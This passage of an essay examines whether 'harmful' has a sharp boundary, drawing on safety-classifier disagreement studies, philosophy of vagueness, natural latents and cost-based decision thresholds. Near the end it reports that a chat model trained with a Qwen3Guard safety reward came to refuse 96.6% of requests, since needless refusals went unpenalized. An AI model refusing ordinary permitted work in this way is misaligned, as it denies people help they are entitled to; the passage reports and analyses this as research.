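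These experiments probably understate how many verdicts depend on arbitrary choices, because they varied only the seed. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that changes in the training data and the learning procedure also produce arbitrary verdicts. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) found that a small sample of models could closely match the amount of disagreement in a set of roughly two million, provided the sample reflected all the important sources of variation. So 35 models may be enough, but varying only their seeds does not show how verdicts would change with different raters.

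### Systems with different makers

Companies that buy a safety classifier choose among products with different training data and policies. Disagreement among these products shows how far "harmful" and similar terms constrain the people who build classifiers, but it isn't evidence of underspecification.

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, gave seven systems more than 1.3 million artificial sentences, most of which combined one of 125 groups with a hateful phrase. The average score ranged from 0.514 for Google's Perspective API to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. Systems that give different scores can still reach the same verdict, because each can have its own threshold. Fasching and Lelkes inferred from the outputs that OpenAI's moderation service flags a sentence at about 0.40 and Mistral's at 0.629. Accounting for these thresholds narrowed the gap between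 the two systems but did not close it. For hateful sentences about "woke people", OpenAI's average was 0.417, just above its threshold, while Mistral's was 0.943.

Some of the conflicts were too large to be about borderline cases of one shared concept. For positive sentences about "alt-right members", Mistral's service gave an average score of 0.957 and GPT-4o gave 0.000. Fasching and Lelkes suggest that Mistral's system treats the mention of certain groups as a main signal of hate speech, while OpenAI's relies more on what the sentence says about them. That is closer to two senses of "hate speech" than to two ways of making one sense precise. The systems are from 2024 and early 2025, and newer versions may behave differently.

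If two classifiers order cases the same way and differ only in where they draw the line, the stricter one flags everything that the other flags. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) ran LlamaGuard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard on the same answers from language models, and they flagged 14%, 17% and 20% on average. If LlamaGuard and ShieldGemma differed only in strictness, they would disagree on 3% of answers. Their agreement was just under 0.5 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Given their flag rates, this implies that they disagreed on about 14% of answers and that ShieldGemma flagged only about 60% of what LlamaGuard did, so no change of threshold would make their verdicts match.

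A language model's own threshold can also be far from people's. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), Anthropic's Haiku labelled 22.3% of 1,251,487 online comments as toxic. It flagged 65.1% of the comments that the human labels counted as toxic and 18.8% of the rest. These rates imply that people labelled only about 7.6% of the comments as toxic, roughly a third of Haiku's share. Engineers can lower Haiku's share by raising the threshold, but its labels also differ from the human ones on which comments are toxic, with a kappa of only 0.25.

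Written rules seem to help different models agree. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gave several models the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky, and they usually assigned the same label. When two models agreed, they also tended to cite the same rules. For one pair, the correlation between how often each model cited the various rules was 0.87 when their labels matched and 0.48 when they differed. A detailed policy can therefore lead different models to the same label on most posts, as we would expect if most posts are clear cases under it. On the remaining posts, the models seem to disagree about which part of the policy matters, and a single word such as "harmful" gives even less guidance about what matters.

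### One model with several boundaries

A single trained model can also give the same text conflicting labels. Engineers often save money by asking a language model to label many texts in one prompt. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) gave five open-weight models with four to nine billion parameters the same 2,000 items per task in random batches of 25. Reshuffling the batches changed 11% to 22% of the models' decisions on whether social-media comments were harmful and whether short student answers were correct. This was 6.5 to 13.3 percentage points more than the share changed by trivial edits, such as rewording the instruction. Reshuffling changed 6% to 15% of decisions for four larger models.

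This hardly showed in standard measures, because a small disturbance in the scores can flip many verdicts. AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, differed from its value for single-item grading by at most 0.033. A disturbance flips only cases whose scores are within about its own size of the threshold, and its typical size is the square root of its variance. In Xie and Alanwar's model, if half of the cases are on each side of the threshold and the batch accounts for a fraction *D* of the variance in scores, the share of flipped verdicts is arccos(1 − *D*)/π, which is 4.5% when *D* is 1% and 14.4% when *D* is 10%.

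Clear cases lie far from the threshold, so they should rarely flip. On the easier task of judging from a review's text whether its star rating was good or bad, only 2.9% to 3.9% of decisions flipped. This fits the idea that borderline cases are less stable, although star ratings differ from harm in other ways.

Averaging over many batches does not recover a single boundary. It gives a stable set of yeses, but labelling each text alone gives a different stable set. The majority verdict from 15 random batches differed from the verdict on the item alone in 8.4% to 17.8% of cases. Xie and Alanwar recommend judging ambiguous items one at a time. That is sensible if a company wants verdicts that don't depend on unrelated texts, but it doesn't make those verdicts the correct ones.

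Researchers can also make separate models agree. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) proposes correcting labels that none of the good models can predict, using extra labelled data to repair models in regions where they are biased, and reconciling pairs of models that disagree. These methods reduced disagreement on several datasets and kept accuracy competitive. Suppose one version of the driver's classifier has its cut-off at 18 hours and 40 minutes and another at 19 hours and 20 minutes. Given enough extra labels, the repairs would bring both cut-offs close to 19 hours if the labels came from the original raters, or close to 21 hours if they came from the lenient raters.

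## Whether simplicity or nature singles out one boundary

Labels are consistent with many cut-offs for "harmful". A defender of a unique boundary can accept this and still argue that one of these cut-offs is better than the others, perhaps because it matches a real division in the world, is simpler than its neighbours, or sorts cases more efficiently.

### Natural properties and reference

The philosopher David Lewis held that some properties are more natural than others, because the things that share them really resemble one another. Green things are alike in colour, but grue things may not be, since a green emerald examined early and a blue one examined late are both grue. According to reference magnetism, a theory that builds on his work, a word refers to the candidate with the best balance of naturalness and fit with how people use the word.

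The theory explains why "harmful" doesn't mean "quarmful", which excludes the reply at 30 hours even though that reply is like the one at 24 but worse. It also gives a reason to prefer "green" to "grue" that doesn't depend on the vocabulary we grew up with.

*Vague Value* (Dougherty 2013) illustrates the theory with "orangutan". If our use of the word comes close to picking out a real biological kind, the word refers to exactly that kind, even where speakers hesitate. Some apes will seem borderline only because we can't discover where the kind ends. Since nature supplies the precision here, "orangutan" avoids the objection many people have to a sharp boundary for "bald", that our messy use of the word could hardly fix an exact number of hairs. If the same were true of "harmful", we would not need Williamson's rule for breaking ties.

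The argument for a unique boundary would go like this:

1. A word refers to the candidate with the best balance of fit with use and naturalness.
2. Many cut-offs fit people's use of "harmful" almost equally well, so a clear difference in naturalness would decide between them.
3. One of these cut-offs is clearly more natural than the others.
4. So "harmful" has that cut-off, even if nobody knows where it is.

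It is harder to show that one cut-off is more natural than the others. If the driver's risk of crashing rises smoothly with every minute awake, no cut-off, including 19 hours, is more natural than its neighbours. But suppose that at 18 hours and 40 minutes she starts to have microsleeps, nodding off for a few seconds at a time. That looks more like a natural boundary. If "harmful" refers to it, the classifier is wrong about the 20 messages from 18 hours and 40 minutes to 18 hours and 59 minutes.

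Microsleeps mark a natural boundary in sleepiness, but "harmful" also applies to poisons, slanders and bad medical advice. A property that followed microsleeps for drivers, liver damage for poisons and something else for slanders would be a patchwork, and so not very natural. Harm in general may be a natural property, but it gives no reason to put the boundary for drivers at 18 hours and 40 minutes.

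Fit and naturalness can also conflict. Suppose the only joint is at 20 hours. If we measure fit by the labels, a cut-off there fits about 0.7 percentage points worse than one at 19 hours, and the word refers to the joint only if its naturalness makes up for that. Reference magnetism doesn't specify how much naturalness makes up for a given loss of fit. The defender could say that there is an exact amount that nobody knows, but then she would be explaining one unknowable boundary by another.

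Even "orangutan" may not have a unique extension. Dougherty imagines Jasmine, an ancestor of today's orangutans who differs from them slightly in her genes. A set of apes that includes her seems just as natural as one that leaves her out, and both are far more natural than the set of harpsichords. If the two sets are equally natural, naturalness can't settle which one "orangutan" refers to, so the word's reference is indeterminate between them. The driver's neighbouring cut-offs also seem equally natural. Someone who holds that naturalness gives "harmful" a precise extension therefore needs harm itself to have a natural boundary with no equally natural one nearby.

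### Moral facts as magnets

"Harmful" is partly evaluative, so its natural boundary might lie in value rather than physiology. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons imagined a Moral Twin Earth, where people use "wrong" to guide their conduct much as we do, but their judgements follow a different moral theory. They and we seem to disagree about what is wrong, rather than talk past each other. Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson think reference magnetism can explain this, because the same moral property attracts the word on both planets.

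If "harmful" works the same way, the original raters and the lenient ones, who split evenly at 21 hours, are talking about one property. The classifiers trained on their labels then can't both be right about it at 20 hours and 30 minutes. This helps the defender, because labels alone gave each pool its own boundary. But the property may still lack a sharp boundary, just as two peoples can have names for the same mountain even if it has no exact edge.

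Williams (2018), in *Normative Reference Magnets*, instead derives the stable reference of "wrong" from a theory of how interpretation fixes the content of thoughts, together with assumptions about what is in fact wrong. So even if moral words have stable reference, it doesn't follow that value has natural joints.

Dougherty asks what explains vague thresholds in ethics. For example, you may save a friend instead of a few strangers but not instead of very many, and thirteen seems borderline. Robust realism, as he uses the term, is the view that moral facts belong to the structure of the world, whatever anyone thinks. A robust realist can say that a moral kind fixes an exact number of strangers, though we don't know what it is. But if moral facts depend on our attitudes or conventions, only human practice could make the threshold exact, and an exact threshold is about as hard to believe in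 as an exact boundary for "bald".

Hidden thresholds would have two awkward consequences. First, there would be moral facts that nobody could know, such as the exact number of cents you must be willing to spend on a taxi to keep a promise to be on time. Some philosophers deny that such facts are possible, because they think a moral fact must be able to guide action. Second, the difference between permissible and wrong may matter less than we thought if it can depend on a single cent. In the driver's case, if the reply becomes harmful at 18 hours and 40 minutes, it is hard to believe that sending it then is much worse than sending it a minute earlier.

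Robust realists don't have to believe in a single threshold. Dougherty cites Richard Boyd, who takes goodness to be a cluster of things that serve human needs and thinks that making the cluster's edges exact would misrepresent it. If several extensions are equally good candidates, none has what Dougherty calls a "special ethical glow", though he allows that their intersection may be special. With admissible cut-offs from 16 to 22 hours, the intersection contains only the replies from 22 hours on. That set might be a better candidate for moral importance than the classifier's *H*, which starts at 19.

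Dougherty also doubts that indecision in language fully explains ethical vagueness. Someone who learns that "red" doesn't settle the case of a reddish-orange patch has nothing more to worry about, since she knows what the patch looks like. But if she must decide whether to destroy a nineteen-week foetus, learning that "permissible" doesn't settle her case won't reassure her, because she still has to decide. Similarly, a friend of the driver may accept that "harmful" doesn't settle the case of 19 hours, but still has to tell her something.

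Knowing where the boundary lies might not settle how to act. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), a reply to a recent paper by Williamson, describes a visitor to Moral Twin Earth who knows both what is wrong and what is "wrong" in the twin sense, but can still ask which to consult when she acts. If she can, even a successful theory of reference would leave that practical question unanswered.

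### Simple functions

Learning algorithms tend to find simple functions among the many that fit their data, and this does much of what naturalness is supposed to do in narrowing down the possible boundaries. Specifying an arbitrary list of verdicts on the driver's 1,381 messages takes 1,381 bits, one for each message. A list with a single cut-off needs at most 11 bits, because there are only 1,382 such lists. Almost any measure of simplicity will therefore rank a list with a single cut-off as simpler than nearly all of the lists without one.

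Simplicity helps much less in choosing between cut-offs. The majority labels in the driver's table allow a first yes anywhere from 18 hours and one minute to 20 hours. The simplest numbers in that range are 19 and 20 in hours, but in days the simplest decimal is 0.8, which is 19 hours and 12 minutes. Changing the language changes the length of a description by at most a fixed number of bits, but that can easily outweigh the few bits that separate 0.8 from 0.79. A defender of simplicity would have to show that one language is right, which is Goodman's problem again.

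When several cut-offs fit the examples, some learners choose one by its position. A support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, puts its cut-off midway between the nearest examples with opposite labels. With a "not harmful" at 18 hours and a "harmful" at 20, the cut-off is 19 hours. If the engineers had asked about 18 hours and 30 minutes instead of 18 hours, and most raters had again said "not harmful", the cut-off would be 19 hours and 15 minutes, even though nobody had changed their mind about harm.

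Enough examples can shrink the version space to a single classifier. Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* that the remaining classifier is correct if the target concept was among the original candidates. A learner that considers only single cut-offs will always end with one, even if "harmful" has no single cut-off.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

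Wentworth (2021), in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, suggests that most of the high-level concepts people use are natural, in the sense that they summarise the information about a thing that is relevant far away from it. For a tree or a gas, this is only a little of the total information. Wentworth hoped to test the hypothesis by building an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that could find the abstractions in any environment. In a talk, Wentworth expected a wide range of cognitive architectures to converge to *approximately* the same concepts.

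Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when such agreement is certain. Alice and Bob predict the same observations but may explain them with different hidden variables. We split the observations into two parts and require each person's variable to satisfy mediation, which means that once we know the variable, one part gives no further information about the other. Alice can be sure that her variable can be worked out from Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy, meaning that it can be worked out from either part alone.

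To prove this, suppose Alice's variable can be computed from either part. The parts then have it in common, so Bob's variable must contain it. Conversely, Bob could use either part as his variable, so Alice's must be computable from each. A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is an example, because it can be determined from any large chunk of the gas and the chunks have nothing else in common.

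"Hot" is not a natural latent, even if we define it exactly as "at least 40 degrees". Each chunk reveals whether the gas is hot, but two chunks of hot gas also share their exact temperature, which "hot" leaves out, so mediation fails. Bob can use the temperature to work out whether the gas is hot by Alice's standard, and just as easily by a standard of 41 degrees. The theorem gives no reason to prefer one standard over another. In the driver's case, the natural variable would likewise be hours awake or degree of risk, rather than a cut-off on either.

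A cut-off can still be a good summary for a particular purpose. *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction* (2021) defines how good an abstraction is relative to the queries we want it to answer. If a seal melts at 40 degrees and we only want to know whether it has melted, "at least 40 degrees" is an excellent summary of the temperature. The seal's melting point determines this cut-off, so a seal that melts at another temperature would need a different one.

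Wentworth and Lorell's worked example shows how agreement fails near a cut-off. Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, computes the median, which is whichever of heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats the process with the same coin. The two results very probably match unless the bias is close to one half. The same holds for two panels of 1,000 raters. At 20 hours, both panels will almost certainly vote "harmful". At 19 hours and six minutes, where the fitted share is 51.7%, they agree only about three times in four, and at 19 hours about half the time.

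The theorem also holds approximately, which makes it useful in practice but weakens what it implies about boundaries. Wentworth and Lorell measure how well two variables match by how much uncertainty remains about one when we know the other. Suppose two classifiers have cut-offs at 18 hours and 40 minutes and at 19 hours and 20 minutes, and all 1,381 messages are equally common. The uncertainty about the first classifier's verdict is about 0.78 bits, and knowing the second's verdict reduces it to about 0.18. The two concepts of harm are fairly close by this measure, yet they conflict on 40 messages. A unique boundary would require an exact match, and even an approximate natural latent is not guaranteed to exist.

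The concept of a tree raises the same difficulty. Logs, saplings, petrified trees and plastic Christmas trees are all somewhat like trees, and which of them a neural network counts as trees will probably depend on its training data, architecture and random seed. A supporter of the hypothesis can reply that the concept is still precise because it is a cluster, which can have an exact centre and spread even if many points lie between it and the next cluster.

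The reply is right about the centre. Suppose harmless and harmful replies are equally common and form bell curves centred on 16 and 22 hours respectively, each with a standard deviation of three hours. The probability that a reply at *n* hours belongs to the harmful cluster is then exactly the score of the driver's classifier, and it reaches one half at 19 hours. If harmless replies become twice as common as harmful ones, it reaches one half at about 20 hours and 2 minutes, although neither cluster has moved. The model also assumes that every reply really belongs to one cluster or the other, which is the point in dispute.

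Most of the evidence for convergence is about central cases. Wentworth and Lorell mention babies who learn a word from a handful of examples, human concepts that seem to appear inside neural networks, and the success of merging separate networks. A child can learn "tree" from a few examples without having any view on whether a log counts as one.

Gomez and colleagues' toxicity experiment comes closer to testing whether classifiers converge at the edge of a predicate. Their classifiers disagreed more on sentences that had divided human annotators than on others, which we would not expect if they converged there. A stricter test would train models on separate data and compare their cut-offs minute by minute.

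"Harmful" is also a harder case than "tree". *A Test Suite for Concepts* observes that work on natural latents repeatedly uses gases, dogs and trees as examples, and very rarely addresses anything as fuzzy as "goodness". Harm involves values, and cultures differ more about values than about which things are trees. The hypothesis could therefore hold for most human concepts without holding for "harmful".

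### Prototypes and borderline regions

Cognitive scientists have a geometrical account of good categories. Peter Gärdenfors represents things as points in a space whose dimensions are qualities, such as hue and brightness, with similar things close together. A concept is a region of this space. Natural concepts have convex regions, so anything on a straight line between two members is also a member. Each concept has a prototype, its most typical instance, and everything else belongs to the concept with the nearest prototype. This rule divides the space into a Voronoi diagram.

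Suppose the prototype of a harmless reply is the one at 11 hours awake and the prototype of a harmful reply is the one at 27. The boundary is then midway between them, at 19 hours, so two numbers are enough to work out all 1,381 verdicts. Gärdenfors thinks such a system is efficient because people only have to remember the prototypes and can work out the rest.

But the boundary depends on how we measure similarity. Suppose the harmless prototype also involves a one-hour drive and the harmful one a four-hour drive, and a driver who has been awake for 20 hours has one hour to go. If we weight both dimensions equally, her squared distance is 9² = 81 from the harmless prototype and 7² + 3² = 58 from the harmful one, so the reply counts as harmful. If we multiply the squared difference in driving time by four, her squared distance from the harmful prototype rises to 49 + 36 = 85, and the reply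 counts as harmless. Efficiency is no reason to prefer either weighting, since both require us to remember the same prototypes.

*Vagueness: A Conceptual Spaces Approach* (Douven, Decock and colleagues 2013) points out that such boundaries are also too thin. Some borderline cases between red and orange are more reddish and others more orange, but if a borderline case had to lie exactly as far from one prototype as from the other, each would be as red as it is orange. In the driver's series, 19 hours would then be the only borderline case.

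Their solution is to let a concept have more than one prototype. When Brent Berlin and Paul Kay asked people to mark the best examples of a colour on a board of coloured chips, people often marked several neighbouring chips. Douven and colleagues therefore start with an area of typical cases for each concept. They choose one point from each area, draw the Voronoi diagram, repeat this for every possible choice, and overlay all the diagrams. A case is clear if it falls in the same category in every diagram, and borderline otherwise.

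Suppose typical harmless replies fall at 8 to 14 hours and typical harmful ones at 24 to 30. The earliest possible boundary is midway between 8 and 24, at 16 hours, and the latest is midway between 14 and 30, at 22. The borderline region therefore runs from 16 to 22 hours, the same range used earlier as the set of admissible cut-offs. Its length is half the combined length of the two typical ranges, so people who accept a wider range of replies as typical should have more borderline cases. Douven and colleagues think experiments could test such predictions.

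The method also allows some borderline cases to be more harmful than others. Douven and colleagues measure the distance from a case to an area as the distance to the area's farthest point. The reply at 20 hours is 12 hours from the farthest typical harmless reply and 10 hours from the farthest typical harmful one, so it is borderline but more harmful than harmless.

A unique boundary would require exactly one prototype for each category and exactly one way of weighing the dimensions. Even the borderline region has sharp edges only if the area of typical cases does. Douven and colleagues see no reason why the typical area should have vague edges, since a person who starts to doubt that a shade is typically red has probably left that area. They also suggest that people are unsure how to weigh the dimensions, which would blur the edges of the borderline region but leave its middle clearly borderline.

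Douven and colleagues admit that the approach works best for perceptual concepts such as colours, and that it is hard to say what a prototypical tall or beautiful person would be. Hampton, whose own threshold model relies on similarity, thinks that abstract concepts may not be based on it. "Harmful" has the same problem as "tall", because a reply can always be more harmful. In the example, the typical harmful replies were at 24 to 30 hours, but people could equally choose 24 to 40, which would move the end of the borderline region from 22 hours to 27.

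## What fixing a decision threshold requires

The labels are compatible with a range of cut-offs, and neither simplicity nor nature narrows the range to one. A company that wants to use the driver's classifier still needs a decision threshold. The standard engineering method for choosing one starts from how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### The costs of a false alarm and a miss

Suppose that whenever the classifier outputs yes, the company withholds the reply and tells the driver to rest or take a taxi. A false alarm, which is a yes for a harmless reply, costs *F*, which might be the price of a taxi the driver didn't need. A miss, which is a no for a harmful reply, costs *M*. Correct verdicts cost nothing.

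If the reply is harmful with probability *p*, a yes is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. A no is wrong with probability *p*, so its expected cost is *pM*. The classifier should therefore output yes when

(1 − *p*)*F* ≤ *pM*, which rearranges to *p* ≥ *F*/(*F* + *M*).

Engineers usually cite Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, for this rule. If we treat the rater share as *p* for the moment, the fitted curve gives these cut-offs:

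| Costs | Threshold | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| A miss costs five times as much (*M* = 5*F*) | 1/6 | about 16 hours 35 minutes |
| Equal costs | 1/2 | 19 hours |
| A false alarm costs five times as much (*F* = 5*M*) | 5/6 | about 21 hours 25 minutes |

When misses are five times as bad as false alarms, the company withholds the reply at 17 hours, although only 21% of raters would call it harmful. The less probable answer can be the better one to give, as noted in lecture slides from SLDS LMU, a statistics group in Munich.

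The company only has to decide how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one miss. It doesn't have to put a price on a crash, because multiplying the costs of a miss and a false alarm by the same number doesn't change the cut-off. If its managers can say only that a miss is four to six times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off could be anywhere from 16 hours and 19 minutes to 16 hours and 55 minutes. To get an exact cut-off, they would have to choose an exact ratio.

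Engineers can also change the effective costs without meaning to. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) point out that the two costs and the frequencies of the two classes affect the best classifier only through a single ratio. Doubling the weight of every "harmful" label in training therefore has the same effect as doubling *M*. With the threshold still at 0.5, the driver's cut-off would move from 19 hours to about 17 hours and 58 minutes. A company that collects extra examples of harmful replies because they are rare may make its classifier stricter without intending to. The size of this effect depends on the learning method, and Elkan argues that the balance of training examples matters little for some standard methods.

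### Calibration

The rule compares the threshold with a probability, so it works only if the classifier's scores can be read as probabilities. A classifier is calibrated if, among all the cases that get a score of 0.2, 20% are positive, and likewise for every other score. Suppose engineers square every score the driver's classifier gives. The messages stay in the same order, but the score now reaches 1/6 at about 18 hours and 27 minutes, nearly two hours later than it should.

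According to example code for scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, engineers can calculate the threshold directly from the costs if the model is calibrated and the data are plentiful and representative. In the example, which concerns credit risk, a miss costs five times as much as a false alarm. A comment in the code gives the threshold as 1/5, but by the rule it should be 1/6. The comment applies *F*/*M*, the threshold for the odds *p*/(1 − *p*), to *p* itself. In the driver's case, the same mistake would delay the cut-off by 20 minutes.

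Calibration isn't enough to make a classifier good. Across the series, the average rater share is about 22%, so a classifier that scored every message 0.22 would be calibrated. With a threshold of 1/6, it would withhold the reply from everyone, including a driver who got up an hour ago.

Engineers also have to specify which event's probability the scores should estimate before they can check calibration. A classifier trained on majority labels can learn a much steeper curve, which gives a score of 0.1% at 18 hours. That is a good estimate of the probability that most raters call the reply harmful, but a very poor estimate of the probability that any one rater does, which is 34%. With a threshold of 1/6, the steeper curve puts the cut-off at about 18 hours and 46 minutes instead of 16 hours and 35 minutes.

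### Whether there is a fact to be uncertain about

"The probability that the reply is harmful" sounds like "the probability that the driver crashes". A crash either happens or doesn't, and we can be uncertain about it beforehand. But if we knew every relevant fact about the driver at 19 hours, including her exact risk of crashing, would there be anything left to be uncertain about?

For an epistemicist, the hidden boundary might be earlier or later than 19 hours, and *p* is the probability that it has already passed. The rater share doesn't measure *p*, because on her view most raters could be wrong. If she thinks the boundary is equally likely to be at any minute between 16 and 22 hours, *p* reaches 1/6 at 17 hours. It is hard to see what evidence could support that distribution over any other.

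To a supervaluationist, the reply at 19 hours is neither definitely harmful nor definitely harmless, so neither verdict is definitely a mistake. The rule assigns one loss to a miss and another to a false alarm, but nothing settles which loss the company should expect. A supervaluationist could weight the losses by the share of admissible precise definitions of "harmful" that the reply meets. With cut-offs from 16 to 22 hours, this again puts the threshold at 17 hours, but the weights no longer represent anyone's chance of being right.

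In *Vagueness as Indecision*, MacFarlane proposes that vagueness is indecision about where to draw lines. He holds that assertions constrain plans for action as well as beliefs about the world. On this view, a rater who hesitates at 19 hours may be undecided about where to draw the line, with no hidden fact to estimate. A company that entered her hesitation into the cost rule as a probability would be treating her indecision as evidence about where the line should go.

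The rater share is still the probability that a randomly chosen rater would call the reply harmful, so we can keep the rule if we reinterpret the costs to match. *M* is then the cost of sending a reply that such a rater would object to, and *F* is the cost of withholding one that she wouldn't. This calculation makes sense for a company that wants few complaints, but less sense for one that wants few crashes, because people's objections may not match the actual danger.

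### Weighing damage without the word "harmful"

The company could instead estimate how much damage to expect from sending the reply. Suppose the expected damage is 0.1(*n* − 12)² for *n* above 12 and zero otherwise, and that withholding the reply causes a loss of 3.6 on the same scale. The damage reaches 3.6 when (*n* − 12)² = 36, so the cut-off is 18 hours. The calculation uses neither the word "harmful" nor any probability that it applies.

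The sorites series also becomes less troubling. At 18 hours and one minute the expected damage is about 3.62, so sending the reply anyway would be only 0.02 worse than withholding it. The stakes change gradually even where the verdict changes abruptly, as we would expect from a difference of one minute.

Setting the numbers required value judgments about whether damage includes the driver's distress or only injuries, and how to compare a broken leg with a night in a motel. If we count the same injuries as twice as bad, the cut-off moves to about 16 hours and 15 minutes. The calculation also assumes that withholding the reply prevents all the damage. If half of the drivers set off regardless, withholding it prevents only half the damage, and the cut-off moves to about 20 hours and 29 minutes.

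A company that already wanted a cut-off at 19 hours could get it by setting the cost of withholding at 4.9, so the method is most useful when people agree on the numbers before they see the resulting cut-off. Even then, the price of a taxi and the risk of a crash may be easier to argue about than whether 19 hours is "harmful", because there is at least some evidence about the first two.

### The threshold as a stipulation

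Whichever method the company uses, it has to settle several matters that training won't settle for it.

| Matter | Choices in the driver's case | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Sense of "harm" | injury only, or distress too | which replies count at all |
| Raters | the original pool or the lenient one | a cut-off of 19 or 21 hours |
| Costs | a miss or a false alarm five times as bad | 16 hours 35 minutes or 21 hours 25 minutes |
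| Encoding | drivers round their hours down or up | up to an hour |
| Authority | the company, a regulator, the drivers | whose costs count |
| Revision | every year, or after a serious crash | how long a bad cut-off lasts |

A cut-off that people settle in this way is a stipulation, so we should ask whether it is useful, not whether it is true. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one. He wanted the new concept to be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful, and as simple as the other requirements allow. His example was the zoologists' concept of a fish, which leaves out whales, though people had once counted them as fish. The new concept let zoologists state more general truths about animals, but they hadn't discovered that the everyday word excluded whales all along.

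By these standards, 19 hours is a fairly good cut-off. It respects the clear cases and is easier to remember than 19 hours and 12 minutes. It is fruitful if it prevents crashes without burdening drivers too much. A cut-off exact to the second would be no more useful to drivers who don't know to the minute when they woke up. Lanius (2021), in *What Is the Value of Vagueness?*, quotes Wittgenstein's remark that what counts as inexact depends on the goal, so it isn't inexact to give our distance from the sun without specifying it to the nearest metre.

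P. F. Strawson objected that explication changes the subject. On this view, someone who wonders whether the reply at 19 hours is harmful in the ordinary sense learns nothing from the company's convention. That seems right, but it counts against the company only if the company claims to have answered her question.

In *When to think like an epistemicist*, Mosdell (2015) defends the epistemicist's way of reasoning on practical grounds, arguing that epistemicism's formal commitments result from good practical reasoning and not from metaphysical necessity. Much of his argument concerns using a formal system such as classical logic in a vague situation, which he thinks requires practical principles to connect the system with what it is supposed to represent.

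The driver's company has reasons to treat each reply as either harmful or not. Its rules build on one another. For example, staff must withhold a harmful reply, and they must record every reply they withhold. If everyone classifies replies this way, they can apply these rules with ordinary logic.

A good reason to assume a boundary is not evidence that one exists, nor is it a reason to put the boundary at 19 hours rather than 18. If raters split evenly at 19 hours, an epistemicist can say that half of them are wrong, but a company that treats the boundary as a working assumption can tell that half only that it has adopted a different line.

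### Third labels and abstention

Perhaps the classifier shouldn't have to answer yes or no. Suppose the company can also refer a message to a human reviewer at a cost of *R*. Referral is the cheapest option when *R* is less than both (1 − *p*)*F* and *pM*, that is, when *p* lies between *R*/*M* and 1 − *R*/*F*. If each kind of error costs 1 and a review costs 0.3, the classifier should refer every message with a score between 0.3 and 0.7, which covers the messages from about 17 hours and 44 minutes to 20 hours and 16 minutes. At these error costs, referral is never worth it if a review costs more than 0.5.

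The company now has two cut-offs instead of one. Both are exact and depend on how bad each possible outcome would be, and given higher-order vagueness we shouldn't expect either to mark an edge of the borderline region of "harmful". The reviewer must also decide eventually, and until then the company is in effect withholding the reply from the driver waiting in her car. Referral is still useful if reviewers can find out things that the classifier can't, such as whether the driver has taken a sedative. If the case is borderline even when all the facts are known, the reviewer has no better way to settle it than the engineers had.

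The safety classifier Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness may depend on the context or the application. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, few examples in the training data fitted this label, so its developers created more. They split the data in half. On each half, they trained a strict model and a loose one by varying the proportion of safe to unsafe examples, then used both models to label the other half. They labeled an example "controversial" when the two models disagreed, and then used a larger model to clean up the labels.

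In the driver's case, engineers could get a strict classifier by doubling the weight of the "harmful" labels and a loose one by doubling the weight of the others. The strict classifier's cut-off would be at about 17 hours 58 minutes and the loose one's at about 20 hours 2 minutes, and every message in between would be labelled "controversial". Tripling the weights would widen that range. The label therefore marks cases where the verdict depends on the training mix, within limits that the developers chose. It doesn't directly measure which cases people find borderline. The report also describes the method inconsistently. It first finds that extra safe examples make a model more permissive, but then describes the strict model as the one trained with them.

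The third label helps Qwen3Guard fit different safety policies. The table gives F1 scores, out of 100, for a four-billion-parameter version on four sets of user prompts. F1 combines the share of flagged prompts that the benchmark labels unsafe with the share of unsafe prompts that the model flags.

| Benchmark | No third label | "Controversial" counts as unsafe | "Controversial" counts as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
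| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Aegis | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.6 | 86.0 | 81.3 |

On the first three benchmarks, one of the two settings beats the model without a third label, and the other does worse. The third label therefore helps only if the user already knows which policy she wants. This is hard to see in the headline results, which use the better setting for each benchmark. Calculated that way, the largest version averages 90.0 on seven sets of English prompts, compared with 87.0 for its best rival, PolyGuard. With either setting fixed for all seven, it averages about 86. On model responses, where the benchmarks' policies differ less, it leads its rivals in either setting.

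Any system that acts on the third label eventually treats it as one of the other two. Qwen3Guard's developers also used Qwen3Guard to train a chat model. In one experiment, the chat model earned a reward of 1 if both its reasoning and its answer were labeled "safe" and 0 otherwise, so "controversial" counted as unsafe. On a test made up mostly of harmful requests, an independent classifier rated all of the trained model's answers safe, but the model refused 96.6% of the requests, up from 12.9%. The cost rule predicts something like this, because the reward did not penalize needless refusals. When *F* is zero, the threshold is also zero, so the best policy is to refuse everything. When the developers added a reward for helpfulness and a penalty for refusals, the refusal rate fell to 5.3%, and the share of answers rated safe fell only to 98.1%.

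### Written policies

A company can also write down what it means by "harmful" and have a model apply the text, but many safety classifiers don't accept risk categories that the user defines. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for such classifiers, lists seven families, of which only three do. A company that adopts one of the other four (Qwen3Guard, LlamaGuard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard) also adopts its maker's categories.

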